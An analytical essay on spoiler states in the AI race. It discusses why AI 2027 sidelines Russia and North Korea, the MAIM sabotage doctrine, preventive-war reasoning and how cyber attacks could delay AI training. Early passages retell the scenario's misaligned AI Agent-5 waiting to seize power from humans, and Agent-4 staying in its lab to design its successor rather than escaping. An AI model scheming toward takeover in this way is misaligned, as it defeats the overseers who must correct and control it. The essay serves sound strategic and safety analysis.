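In AI 2027, American officials ask in August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Diplomats wonder whether America and China could avoid a nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Here Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the MAIM paper, which argues that states will sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Two months later in the story, OpenBrain's AI warns the president that an all-out race could lead China to start a war, perhaps a nuclear one.

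The paper accepts that a nuclear-armed state might fight rather than lose the AI race, but it applies this idea only to China, whose nuclear stockpile is about a seventh the size of Russia's.

In some ways, China is a more obvious spoiler than Russia. It is the explicit target of "We win, they lose", it has spies inside OpenBrain, and its own AI systems can explain to its leaders what is coming. Russia would know less and might find out later. But weapons designed to defeat China could also be used against Russia. A footnote in AI 2027 lists undersea drones that could track an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, so that the enemy could not retaliate. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that this would take a few thousand drones. If Russia learned that an American factory was producing them, hearing that they were meant for Chinese submarines would do little to reassure it.

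Another footnote suggests that nuclear arsenals still matter after superintelligence arrives. In the race ending, Agent-5, the misaligned successor to Agent-4, could plausibly seize power at once in late 2027 but decides to wait, partly because humans still have advantages such as access to nuclear weapons, and might use them to stop it for good. The American government would therefore probably have to be careful around nuclear weapons too.

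The footnotes to AI 2027 also contain a role that a spoiler state could have played. American officials fear what a rogue AI might do with an American adversary more than what it might do alone. AI 2027 compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and returned to destroy it with the help of rival cities. A state that had lost the AI race would have an obvious motive to shelter an escaped model, since it might otherwise never have one as good. But Agent-4 never tries to escape, because it expects to gain more by staying in OpenBrain's data centres, where people trust it and let it design its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain this choice and admit they could be wrong about it, so the omission here is clearly deliberate.

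### North Korea and Iran

Neither Iran nor North Korea is named in the story, the two endings or the footnotes. Iran is covered only as part of the Middle East. When Russia hints at countermeasures, the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as they realise that they are becoming irrelevant. The passage does not mention the rest of Asia, so it leaves out North Korea entirely. A footnote also gives a new war in the Middle East as an example of a crisis that the president might prioritise over AI.

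Iran has no known nuclear weapon and no large AI project, so in April 2025 there was little reason to give it a role in a scenario looking two years ahead. The footnote about a Middle Eastern war was still a good guess. The United States struck Iran two months after the scenario came out and was at war with it again in 2026. Such a war could affect an AI race simply by taking up the time of the people who are supposed to manage it.

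North Korea is harder to dismiss because it has nuclear weapons and experienced hackers, and the theft of a model is a main event in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. They say that Russia could not carry out such a theft. They may have thought the same of North Korea, but they do not say so.

### Why these states are missing

A shortage of compute is the explanation for Russia's minor role that best fits *AI 2027*, in which the side with more chips keeps pulling ahead. It could also explain why Russia has no notable AGI project, which *AI 2027* gives as the reason stolen secrets are of little use to it. After the American government merges the leading companies' resources, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as the main reason OpenBrain regains its lead. If AI systems do all the research, a country with very few chips can hardly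 affect who wins.

Compute is a much better measure of a country's ability to compete in AI than of its ability to interfere. A much weaker state could exploit several of the vulnerabilities in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that the fibre cables joining OpenBrain's data centres are fully secure against eavesdroppers, and they imagine spies smuggling small drones to within a few kilometres of a data centre. A weaker state could also use propaganda bots like those in the scenario. So although Russia's lack of chips is a good reason to leave it out of the contest for the best model, it doesn't justify leaving Russia out of the scenario altogether.

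A simpler possibility is that readers would get lost if they also had to keep track of Russian, Indian, Israeli and North Korean plans. The scenario already follows only one fictional company in each country it focuses on and treats the other companies as a group, even though its authors think several Chinese firms have strong AGI projects.

This explains why Russia has a small part, but not why its one threat has no consequences. Kokotajlo and colleagues put much of the material that would have slowed the main story into footnotes and appendices. One note, on how fast robot factories could reproduce themselves, compares the weight of the Empire State Building with the yearly output of a Tesla factory in Shanghai. They could have used another for a paragraph on Russia's countermeasures, even if it only explained why those would fail.

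The writers' nationality and intended readers may also have influenced AI 2027, but they are a weak explanation for the absence of Russia in particular. The scenario takes place mostly inside OpenBrain and the White House, and occasionally in Beijing, and even America's allies appear mainly as outsiders who haven't been told what is happening. But American foreign-policy experts have written about Russia for most of a century, and the Washington-based Center for a New American Security included Russia in its study of AI and nuclear weapons.

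Professional background seems more important than nationality, because people who compare AI laboratories for a living will naturally think first of the countries that have leading ones. The notes introduce Kokotajlo and Lifland through their records as forecasters, and the other authors come from AI safety research, AI policy and blogging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in a crisis, and received comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* mentions dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. It does not mention specialists in Russia or nuclear strategy, though some may have been among those who commented.

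The remaining explanation is that if the leader of the race soon becomes too powerful for anyone to resist, the countries far behind do not matter, however many warheads they have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential series of essays that presents the race as one between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, perhaps even against nuclear-armed opponents. Better sensors could find their submarines, he suggested, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage their weapons before launch.

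Someone who believes that far better AI would make it easy to disarm a large nuclear power has a principled reason to ignore Russia. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would be easy. The belief also concerns the end of the AI race, and a spoiler state can act before then. How much a state like Russia matters therefore depends on how long it has between realising what is happening and losing the ability to respond.

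In *AI 2027*, the public and most foreign governments learn about Agent-4 in October 2027. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so Russia has two months to react in the first and six in the second. Russian passivity is believable on this schedule, because a government that had barely thought about AI could easily spend that time arguing over whether the reports were true.

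It is much less believable that the leak would surprise Moscow if AI advances more slowly. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower. Two months would then become ten, and Russian spies, who are already stealing algorithmic secrets, might give Moscow some warning before the leak.

Superintelligence would not disarm Russia immediately, because someone would first have to build the undersea drones and missile interceptors. Both endings of AI 2027 show this taking time. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting car factories only in February 2028 and hopes to produce a million robots a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, the two leading powers are "bristling with new weapons" by 2029. Russia's nuclear forces would probably survive for much of 2028, while its leaders watched the weapons that could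 destroy those forces being built. A theory of rapid dominance therefore does not explain why Russia does so little in 2028, though it can explain why Russia has no part in the world of 2030.

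## When a state that cannot win the race has reason to disrupt it

War harms everyone who fights it, so governments in a dispute should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers, which he called a commitment problem, is that a state about to become much stronger cannot bind itself now to behave well later. A country losing the race for advanced AI would face this problem with the leader.

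Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 40 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. Now suppose one of them will soon be certain to win. It can promise to leave the other with 45 for good, which both would prefer to fighting today, but once it is stronger it could take everything. Even if neither government has lied or misjudged the other, the declining state attacks, because fighting now is worth 40 and waiting may leave it with nothing.

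Scholars call this a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. A state that is neither aggressive nor badly informed can still have reason to attack if it expects a large shift in power and doubts the promises of the state that will gain from it.

### Promises from a future dominant power

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival, and it identifies two difficulties. First, AI could make today's penalties for breaking a promise trivial. A fine or trade embargo that would hurt the United States now might matter little if AI had multiplied its economy. Second, intentions change. A president may promise restraint sincerely and then leave office, or may stop wanting restraint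 once domination is easy.

The usual penalties for breaking a promise look weak here. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need anything from them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses Russia as its example of a country that would not be reassured by American promises.

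Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure. Russian leaders might doubt that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence, that the United States is close to such a system, or that it would use one to destroy their state. They might also expect any American lead to be temporary. A modest increase in their confidence could then keep them from attacking.

One proposed measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. This is better than a speech because it would restrict the model as well as the person using it. But Russia would have to verify that the Pentagon was running the model it had inspected, and that nobody was training another without the rule. Few governments would give an adversary that much access to their most important military technology.

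### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If promises cannot reassure the states that are behind, they may try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which *AI 2027* cites, argues that the great powers are already in this situation. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect sabotage from its rivals.

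The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, a state would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence, rather than retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe actions: spying, covert tampering with training, open cyber attacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities.

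*Superintelligence Strategy* gives two reasons why rivals would act. A state that kept control of a superintelligence could threaten everyone else's survival, and so could a superintelligence that escaped its makers. The paper also cites earlier cases in which people considered preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed it against the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, so these examples are better evidence that fear of a rising rival makes people consider extreme measures than that governments will take them.

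Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states agree on what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that the threat of sabotage slows the race without starting a war. Their critics often reject these recommendations but accept part of the prediction.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can threaten only the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems run AI research with no human involvement, and leave safer work alone. This would give the leading state a reason to comply. Even if it pressed on, it would have to spend time and money on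 protection.

This dispute matters less for a spoiler state than for a plan to keep the peace. If the leading state ignores the threat of sabotage, deterrence has failed, but the sabotage itself can still succeed.

MAIM is harder to keep stable with more than two countries, because every country capable of sabotage must be satisfied or deterred separately. Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, but also say that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable. An inspection agreement that satisfied China might not satisfy Russia, which would still have reason to attack.

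Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as actors whom the great powers should deny advanced chips. North Korea would presumably be one of these states, but denying it chips would do little to stop it from interfering with somebody else's data centre.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a standoff of this kind can last only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that rival governments can no longer watch and sabotage them. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. North Korea makes the balance harder to strike, because defences that Chinese or Russian intelligence can penetrate may also let in North Korean hackers.

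### Delaney's estimate, with Russia in China's place

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China will then act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
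- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. However, his second claim already includes that delay. His numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China fears for its power and carries out a damaging attack, and a 25 percent chance that both happen and the United States gives way. These are one researcher's judgements, but the 42 percent figure is more relevant to a spoiler, which can do harm whether or not its victim gives way.

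Delaney uses China as his example for simplicity and says that Russia could take its place. He adds that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. That is plausible for the second claim, but replacing China with Russia affects all three claims.

**Would Russia expect to lose its power?** Russia's standing depends more on nuclear weapons than China's does, since China also has an enormous economy. If AI neutralised both arsenals, Russia would have less left. But Russia's arsenal is far larger than China's, which gives its leaders more reason to believe that some warheads would survive. They may also understand the danger later than China's leaders would. Delaney's 70 percent estimate for China rests largely on China watching American progress closely and understanding what it means. A somewhat lower figure seems reasonable for Russia.

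One of the strongest reasons for China not to attack the American AI project is that it might catch up, either through its own work or by stealing American models. Russia's shortage of chips rules out both routes. Because of Western sanctions, Russia also has less trade to lose than China. Both countries have reason to fear American retaliation, though, and if China is likely to sabotage the American project anyway, Russia would be tempted to let China take the risk. That temptation does not appear in Delaney's two-player version.

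Russia's greatest weakness is that its threats are unlikely to make the United States back down. China can offer to slow its own AI programme in exchange for an American slowdown, and Delaney counts this as a reason to expect a deal. Russia has no comparable programme to slow. If the United States stopped its programme because of Russian threats alone, it would risk handing the lead to China. American leaders would therefore be much more likely to strengthen their defences, or hit back, than to stop.

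If, to use invented figures, the first estimate fell to 50 percent and the second rose to 80, the chance of a damaging attack would be 40 percent, almost the same as for China. If the third fell to 30 percent, the chance of both a damaging attack and the United States backing down would be only 12 percent. On these figures, Russia is about as likely as China to disrupt the race but much less likely to get a settlement out of it.

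Delaney also observes that attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting, for example over Taiwan. Iran has already fought the United States, so it would not have to break a long peace to attack. But the wars have given its government more urgent concerns than superintelligence, and if it did attack AI sites, it would probably do so as part of the existing conflict, not to prevent a future loss of power. North Korea's leaders have reason to worry early because their arsenal is so small, but they would also have the least chance of surviving an American response.

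### An invented example

The decision to attack can be written as a simple comparison. A state attacks if

q × p × L > C + r × W

q is the chance that the attack works, p is the chance that a rival would otherwise dominate the state, and L is how bad that would be. C is the state's direct loss from attacking, r is the chance that the attack leads to a wider war, and W is how bad that war would be. All the numbers below are invented.

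| Case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that cannot catch up | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 | Yes |
| A competitor with an even chance of catching up | 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 | 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 | No |
| A state that cannot catch up, if success only buys a delay | 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 | 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 | No |

The competitor could launch the same attack and would suffer the same losses as the state that cannot catch up, but it has another way to avoid being dominated, which halves p and makes the attack no longer worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion without numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks war with its adversaries unless those adversaries do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can win. They name both Russia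 and China as countries with reason to attack, but Russia can hardly believe it will win.

Delaying the leader would help Russia less than it would help China. If sabotage set the leading American company back by a year, China could use the year to overtake it. Russia would be safer for that year but has too few chips to use it to win. It would have to attack again, or hope that a treaty or a Chinese recovery would solve the problem in the meantime. Russia's shortage of chips therefore gives it more reason to fear the outcome of the race but makes each attack less valuable.

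The decision to attack also depends on the means available. Suppose a state that cannot catch up would gain 50 from a successful attack and lose 100 in a war. A covert cyber attack might have a 10 percent chance of success, a 1 percent chance of causing a war and a direct loss of 0.5. The expected gain would be 5 and the expected loss 1.5, so the state would go ahead. A missile attack might have a 40 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of causing a war and a direct loss of 5. The expected gain would be 20 and the expected loss 35, so the state would hold back. A state that reasoned this way would probably begin with small, deniable attacks, even though these are the least likely to work.

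Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models. That suggests better security at AI companies could make war more likely. In the example it would not, because the missile attack is a bad choice whether or not the cyber attack is available. But the missile attack would be worthwhile if the state thought it had less than a 15 percent chance of leading to a wider war, and blocking the cyber attack could then push the state towards it.

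None of these quantities can be measured in advance, and small errors in them can reverse the result. The table also treats domination and a major war as equally bad. If the war were twice as bad, the state that cannot catch up would face an expected loss of 11 from disruption and would hold back. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know exactly when Russia would act. The comparison is more useful for showing which beliefs would have to change for Russia to decide differently, and Russian leaders would form those beliefs from poor information.

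### What Moscow could see, and what it would believe

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot watch each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it, and it takes place in many companies at once. Spying could also raise tensions, because intelligence gathered to monitor a rival's progress can help a state copy it.

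A state with bad information might sabotage an ordinary cloud-computing project because it looks like a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid until it is too late. Arnold's examples involve the United States and China, but Russia would be at greater risk of both errors, because a country without a leading AI company has fewer people who can tell a real breakthrough from a marketing claim.

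Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. The first point is a fair defence of their proposal, since inspections could improve visibility. But without inspections, a mistaken attack is still just as likely.

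A government that knew everything about a rival's AI work might still not believe that superintelligence was coming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Early work on superintelligence may look the same as building a better office assistant.

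Rendall and colleagues then give the opposite case. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, and a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The comparison is limited because both sides in 1962 knew what a nuclear missile could do, while a Russian leader would have to rely on technical advisers to conclude that a rival's AI was comparably dangerous.

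American statements may make that easier. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve lasting military superiority and an "eternal 1991". Amodei presumably means the triumph of democracy, but in Moscow 1991 is remembered as the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

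Private development of AI may not reassure rival states. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Russian officials could similarly link today's AI companies to the Pentagon, even where the actual ties are loose.

Fearon himself raises a more basic doubt about whether AI would change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the large shift in power that creates the commitment problem may never come. The danger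 of war would then depend on whether Russian leaders agreed with him.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines the political pressures for preventive war in three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms, but that states are relatively more likely to fight one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader may therefore be a greater danger to its closest follower than the follower is to the leader. Russia would be an unlikely target of a war to preserve a monopoly, since it has no project close enough to threaten one.

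Their conclusion is a useful check on the more dramatic writing about MAIM, but it concerns only war. A state could sabotage a training run or steal a model without starting a war, and the invented example suggests that such attacks could be worthwhile even when war is not. A small attack could also cause an unplanned war. For example, if Russia sabotaged an American data centre and left little trace, the American government might blame China.

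### Siding with a superpower, bargaining or waiting

A government that cannot win could, rather than sabotage its rivals, ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins, a strategy that some writers on AI call the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war on the way. Even then, the weaker state would depend on its patron for its survival, and the patron's promises would suffer from the same commitment problem as everyone else's.

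China is Russia's only plausible patron. Britain, France and Japan are in effect making a similar bet on the United States, though as long-standing allies they have more reason to trust it. Russia would have an advantage that most clients lack, because China could not simply dictate to it as long as Russia's nuclear forces could survive an attack.

The choice of patron also affects the value of sabotage, because China would probably take the lead if Russia disabled the leading American project. Suppose Russian leaders counted American domination as a loss of 100 and Chinese domination as a loss of 60. A successful attack would then spare them only 40, and its expected benefit would fall from 10 to 4, below the expected loss of 6. If they feared Chinese domination as much as American domination, they would gain nothing. Russia's reason to sabotage the United States therefore depends partly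 on how much it trusts China.

Russia could offer to refrain from sabotage in return for a share of what AI produces. Both sides could gain, since the leading state would avoid damage and Russia would avoid the risk of war. But a promise of future wealth has little value if the leading state can cancel it after becoming dominant. Chips and model weights are more convincing because Russia would already have them, though both would soon be out of date. An agreement that left Russia's nuclear deterrent intact would be worth more but harder to verify.

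The leader would also have to trust Russia, which could take the payment and attack anyway. Exchanging small concessions in stages would limit how much either side could lose if the other cheated. This approach would work best with what Stedman calls a limited spoiler and could backfire with a greedy one.

Waiting is the easiest choice, and often a sensible one. AI progress might stall, China might act first, or the danger might turn out to be smaller than it seemed. In the invented example, the state believes it has a 50 percent chance of being dominated, and attacking now has a net benefit of 4. Suppose that by waiting a year it would learn whether the true chance was 10 or 90 percent, with both equally likely. At 10 percent it would do nothing, for a net benefit of 0, and at 90 percent it would attack, for a net benefit of 12. Waiting is therefore better, because its average net benefit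 is 6 rather than 4.

That is true only if the attack remains as likely to succeed. If stronger defences cut the chance of success from 20 to 10 percent during the year, waiting would be worth only 1.5, and the state would do better to attack at once. Delaney lists hardening data centres as a step for those who want the United States to race ahead, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of such work could alarm rivals. The example gives some support to their concern, because a slow, visible effort to make data centres invulnerable would give a frightened state a reason to attack before the work was finished. Improvements it discovered only after they were complete would not.

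### Runners-up in simulation games

No country has yet faced this decision, so some researchers have studied it through games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The standard game has four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes rolling dice.

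The teams also have scores for soft, military and cyber power. Early in the game, they mostly used cyber power for spying and theft, but near the end it was often decisive. Military force seldom played a major part until the end.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI in the game. The attackers usually acted as a bloc. For instance, the Chinese government and Tencent launched a joint cyber operation against Alphabet. Military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong incentive to deploy their AI in a hurry.

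This fits the logic of preventive attack. A runner-up with a fair chance of catching up can wait, but that chance disappears as the leader gets close to winning. However, these runners-up were competitors with large AI programmes, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about Russia.

The designers tried adding teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed it to early, less structured versions of the game. These teams could do little and tended not to affect the outcome much. If the same is true outside the game, leaving Russia out of AI scenarios is more reasonable than it appears.

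The finding deserves a little weight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention it in a footnote and do not say how many such games there were or which countries the extra teams represented. A team without AI research may have few options in a game about AI research, whereas the real Russian government has spies, hackers and nuclear weapons. In the game, the facilitator judges how much damage these can do.

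The main results have similar weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper with one other person. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, and they probably take superintelligence more seriously than a typical general or foreign minister would. The players also risked nothing worse than losing a game, which makes it easier to order an attack.

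Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that more teams would make little difference, but they still recommend a wargame with many more actors. That game would need to give a Russian team's nuclear weapons and intelligence services as much weight as its shortage of chips. The team would also need players who know how the Russian government makes decisions and who are not told at the start that superintelligence is real.

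## Cyber attacks and influence operations

A state that wanted to slow the leader in AI without starting a war would probably begin with cyber attacks. Russia, North Korea and Iran all have experienced hackers, and each has carried out major attacks abroad since the start of 2025. How much such attacks would matter in an AI race depends largely on how long they could delay a developer with billions of dollars and thousands of engineers.

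### What an attack could do to an AI project

There is no well-documented public case of a government sabotaging the training of a frontier model, so estimates of how long sabotage would delay training have to draw on accidents and on attacks in other industries. The ranges below are rough judgements based on this evidence, and assume the developer can pay for spare equipment and outside help.

| What the attackers do | Likely delay | What could make it worse |
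|---|---|---|
| Cut a data centre's power or cooling | Hours to days | Damage to equipment that takes months to replace |
| Corrupt software the developer relies on | Days to weeks | Intruders who remain hidden after the clean-up |
| Degrade a training run unnoticed | Weeks to a few months | Late discovery |
| Steal money for other operations | None directly | Whatever the money buys |

AI developers are used to interruptions. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and in one 54-day period the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times. The company still spent more than 90 percent of that time training. Its software regularly saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so each stoppage erased only the work done since the last copy.

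A loss of power or cooling would take longer to fix. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, for about ten hours. Hackers might do more harm than that accident did, but chips shut down automatically when they overheat. To cause a delay of months, attackers would have to get past several separate safety systems and destroy equipment that is slow to replace.

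In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware called NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. In March 2026 the Iran-linked group Handala attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Straight Arrow News' *Iran-linked hackers targeting critical US energy and water infrastructure* calls the attack crippling, and Stryker needed about three weeks to return to full operation. An AI developer should recover about as fast, though it would also have to check that nobody had altered its code or models.

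Hidden sabotage of a training run could cause a longer delay. Suppose attackers begin to corrupt a 90-day run on day 30 and engineers notice on day 60. The developer has to go back to its last clean checkpoint, so it loses 30 days plus the time it takes to find the cause. But engineers watch a run constantly and test the model as it learns. Those tests are likely to reveal tampering large enough to ruin a model, and any tampering they miss may do little harm. Developers already look for faulty arithmetic because chips can make errors without signalling them. Google expected such errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two.

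The closest documented case to a foreign hacker sabotaging AI training involved an insider. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with an AI model's training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance denied reports that the sabotage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. A foreign hacker would first have to gain the access that the intern already had.

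Iran has been a target of this kind of sabotage. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 while their operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

### Russia's attacks on power systems

Russian hackers have caused power cuts, but only short ones. In December 2015 they cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

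Their most serious recent attack was on Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The hackers disrupted communications but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat, according to Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026).

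A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how hackers shut down its steam turbine and water-treatment system. Staff responded quickly, so the outage was brief and nobody lost heating, but the investigation took more than three months. The hackers used a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack, and the underlying weakness is probably common in other countries. A data centre hit in this way might be running again within a day, but its owner might be unable to rule out a second attack for months.

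Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to the FSB, the domestic security service. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, a unit of military intelligence, though ESET had only medium confidence. The difference hardly matters to a government deciding whether to retaliate against Russia.

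### The cyber war that experts expected in 2022

It is easy to expect too much from cyber attacks, as many Western officials and commentators did in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They thought the war would open with attacks that paralysed Ukraine's power, communications and banks. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, feared that malware would spread into NATO countries and draw them into the war. A few specialists disagreed. Two weeks before the invasion, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk argued in *There Is No Cyber "Shock and Awe"* (2022) that cyber operations are usually too slow and unreliable to cause such paralysis.

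About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut off remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped a Russian attack on the power grid that could have left about two million people without electricity. At the end of that year, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that destructive cyber attacks had done negligible damage after the first weeks of the war.

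In a worse attack in December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, some for several days. The forecasts were wrong about the scale and timing of the damage, but Russian hackers could still cripple a large company for a week.

Russia's cyber attacks had limited effect in the war in Ukraine partly because a missile can destroy a substation that hackers might need months to reach. A state trying to slow an AI rival in peacetime would not have that option, so its hackers might matter more than Russia's did. However, Ukraine also held out because its defenders had years of practice and help from companies such as Microsoft, and a leading AI developer would have similar expertise from the start.

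### North Korean theft and poisoned software

North Korea's hackers mainly steal money. *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (FBI, 2025) blames them for the February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. In October 2026 they apparently stole four times as much from Binance, the world's largest exchange. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (TRM Labs, 2026) puts the amount at $6.36 billion, most of which left Binance in about 20 minutes. TRM, which traces cryptocurrency, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, totaling $12.8 billion, of which $7.4 billion was stolen in 2026.

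The FBI attributed the Binance theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and two tracing companies had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft. President Trump was less sure, telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). North Korea's foreign ministry had called earlier accusations of cybercrime "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

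Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that Binance began restoring withdrawals three days after the theft, having already replaced most of the stolen assets with its own money. Other companies helped to freeze a large part of what was stolen. TRM estimates that the thieves still hold $2.4 billion in currencies that no company can freeze.

At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H100 chips, more than ten times T1's count for the whole of Russia. North Korea could not buy that many chips because of export controls, the cost of laundering the money and the more than 100 megawatts the chips would draw. But the money could pay for years of hacking, bribery and smuggling on a smaller scale. Investigators believe that much of the money goes to nuclear weapons and missiles.

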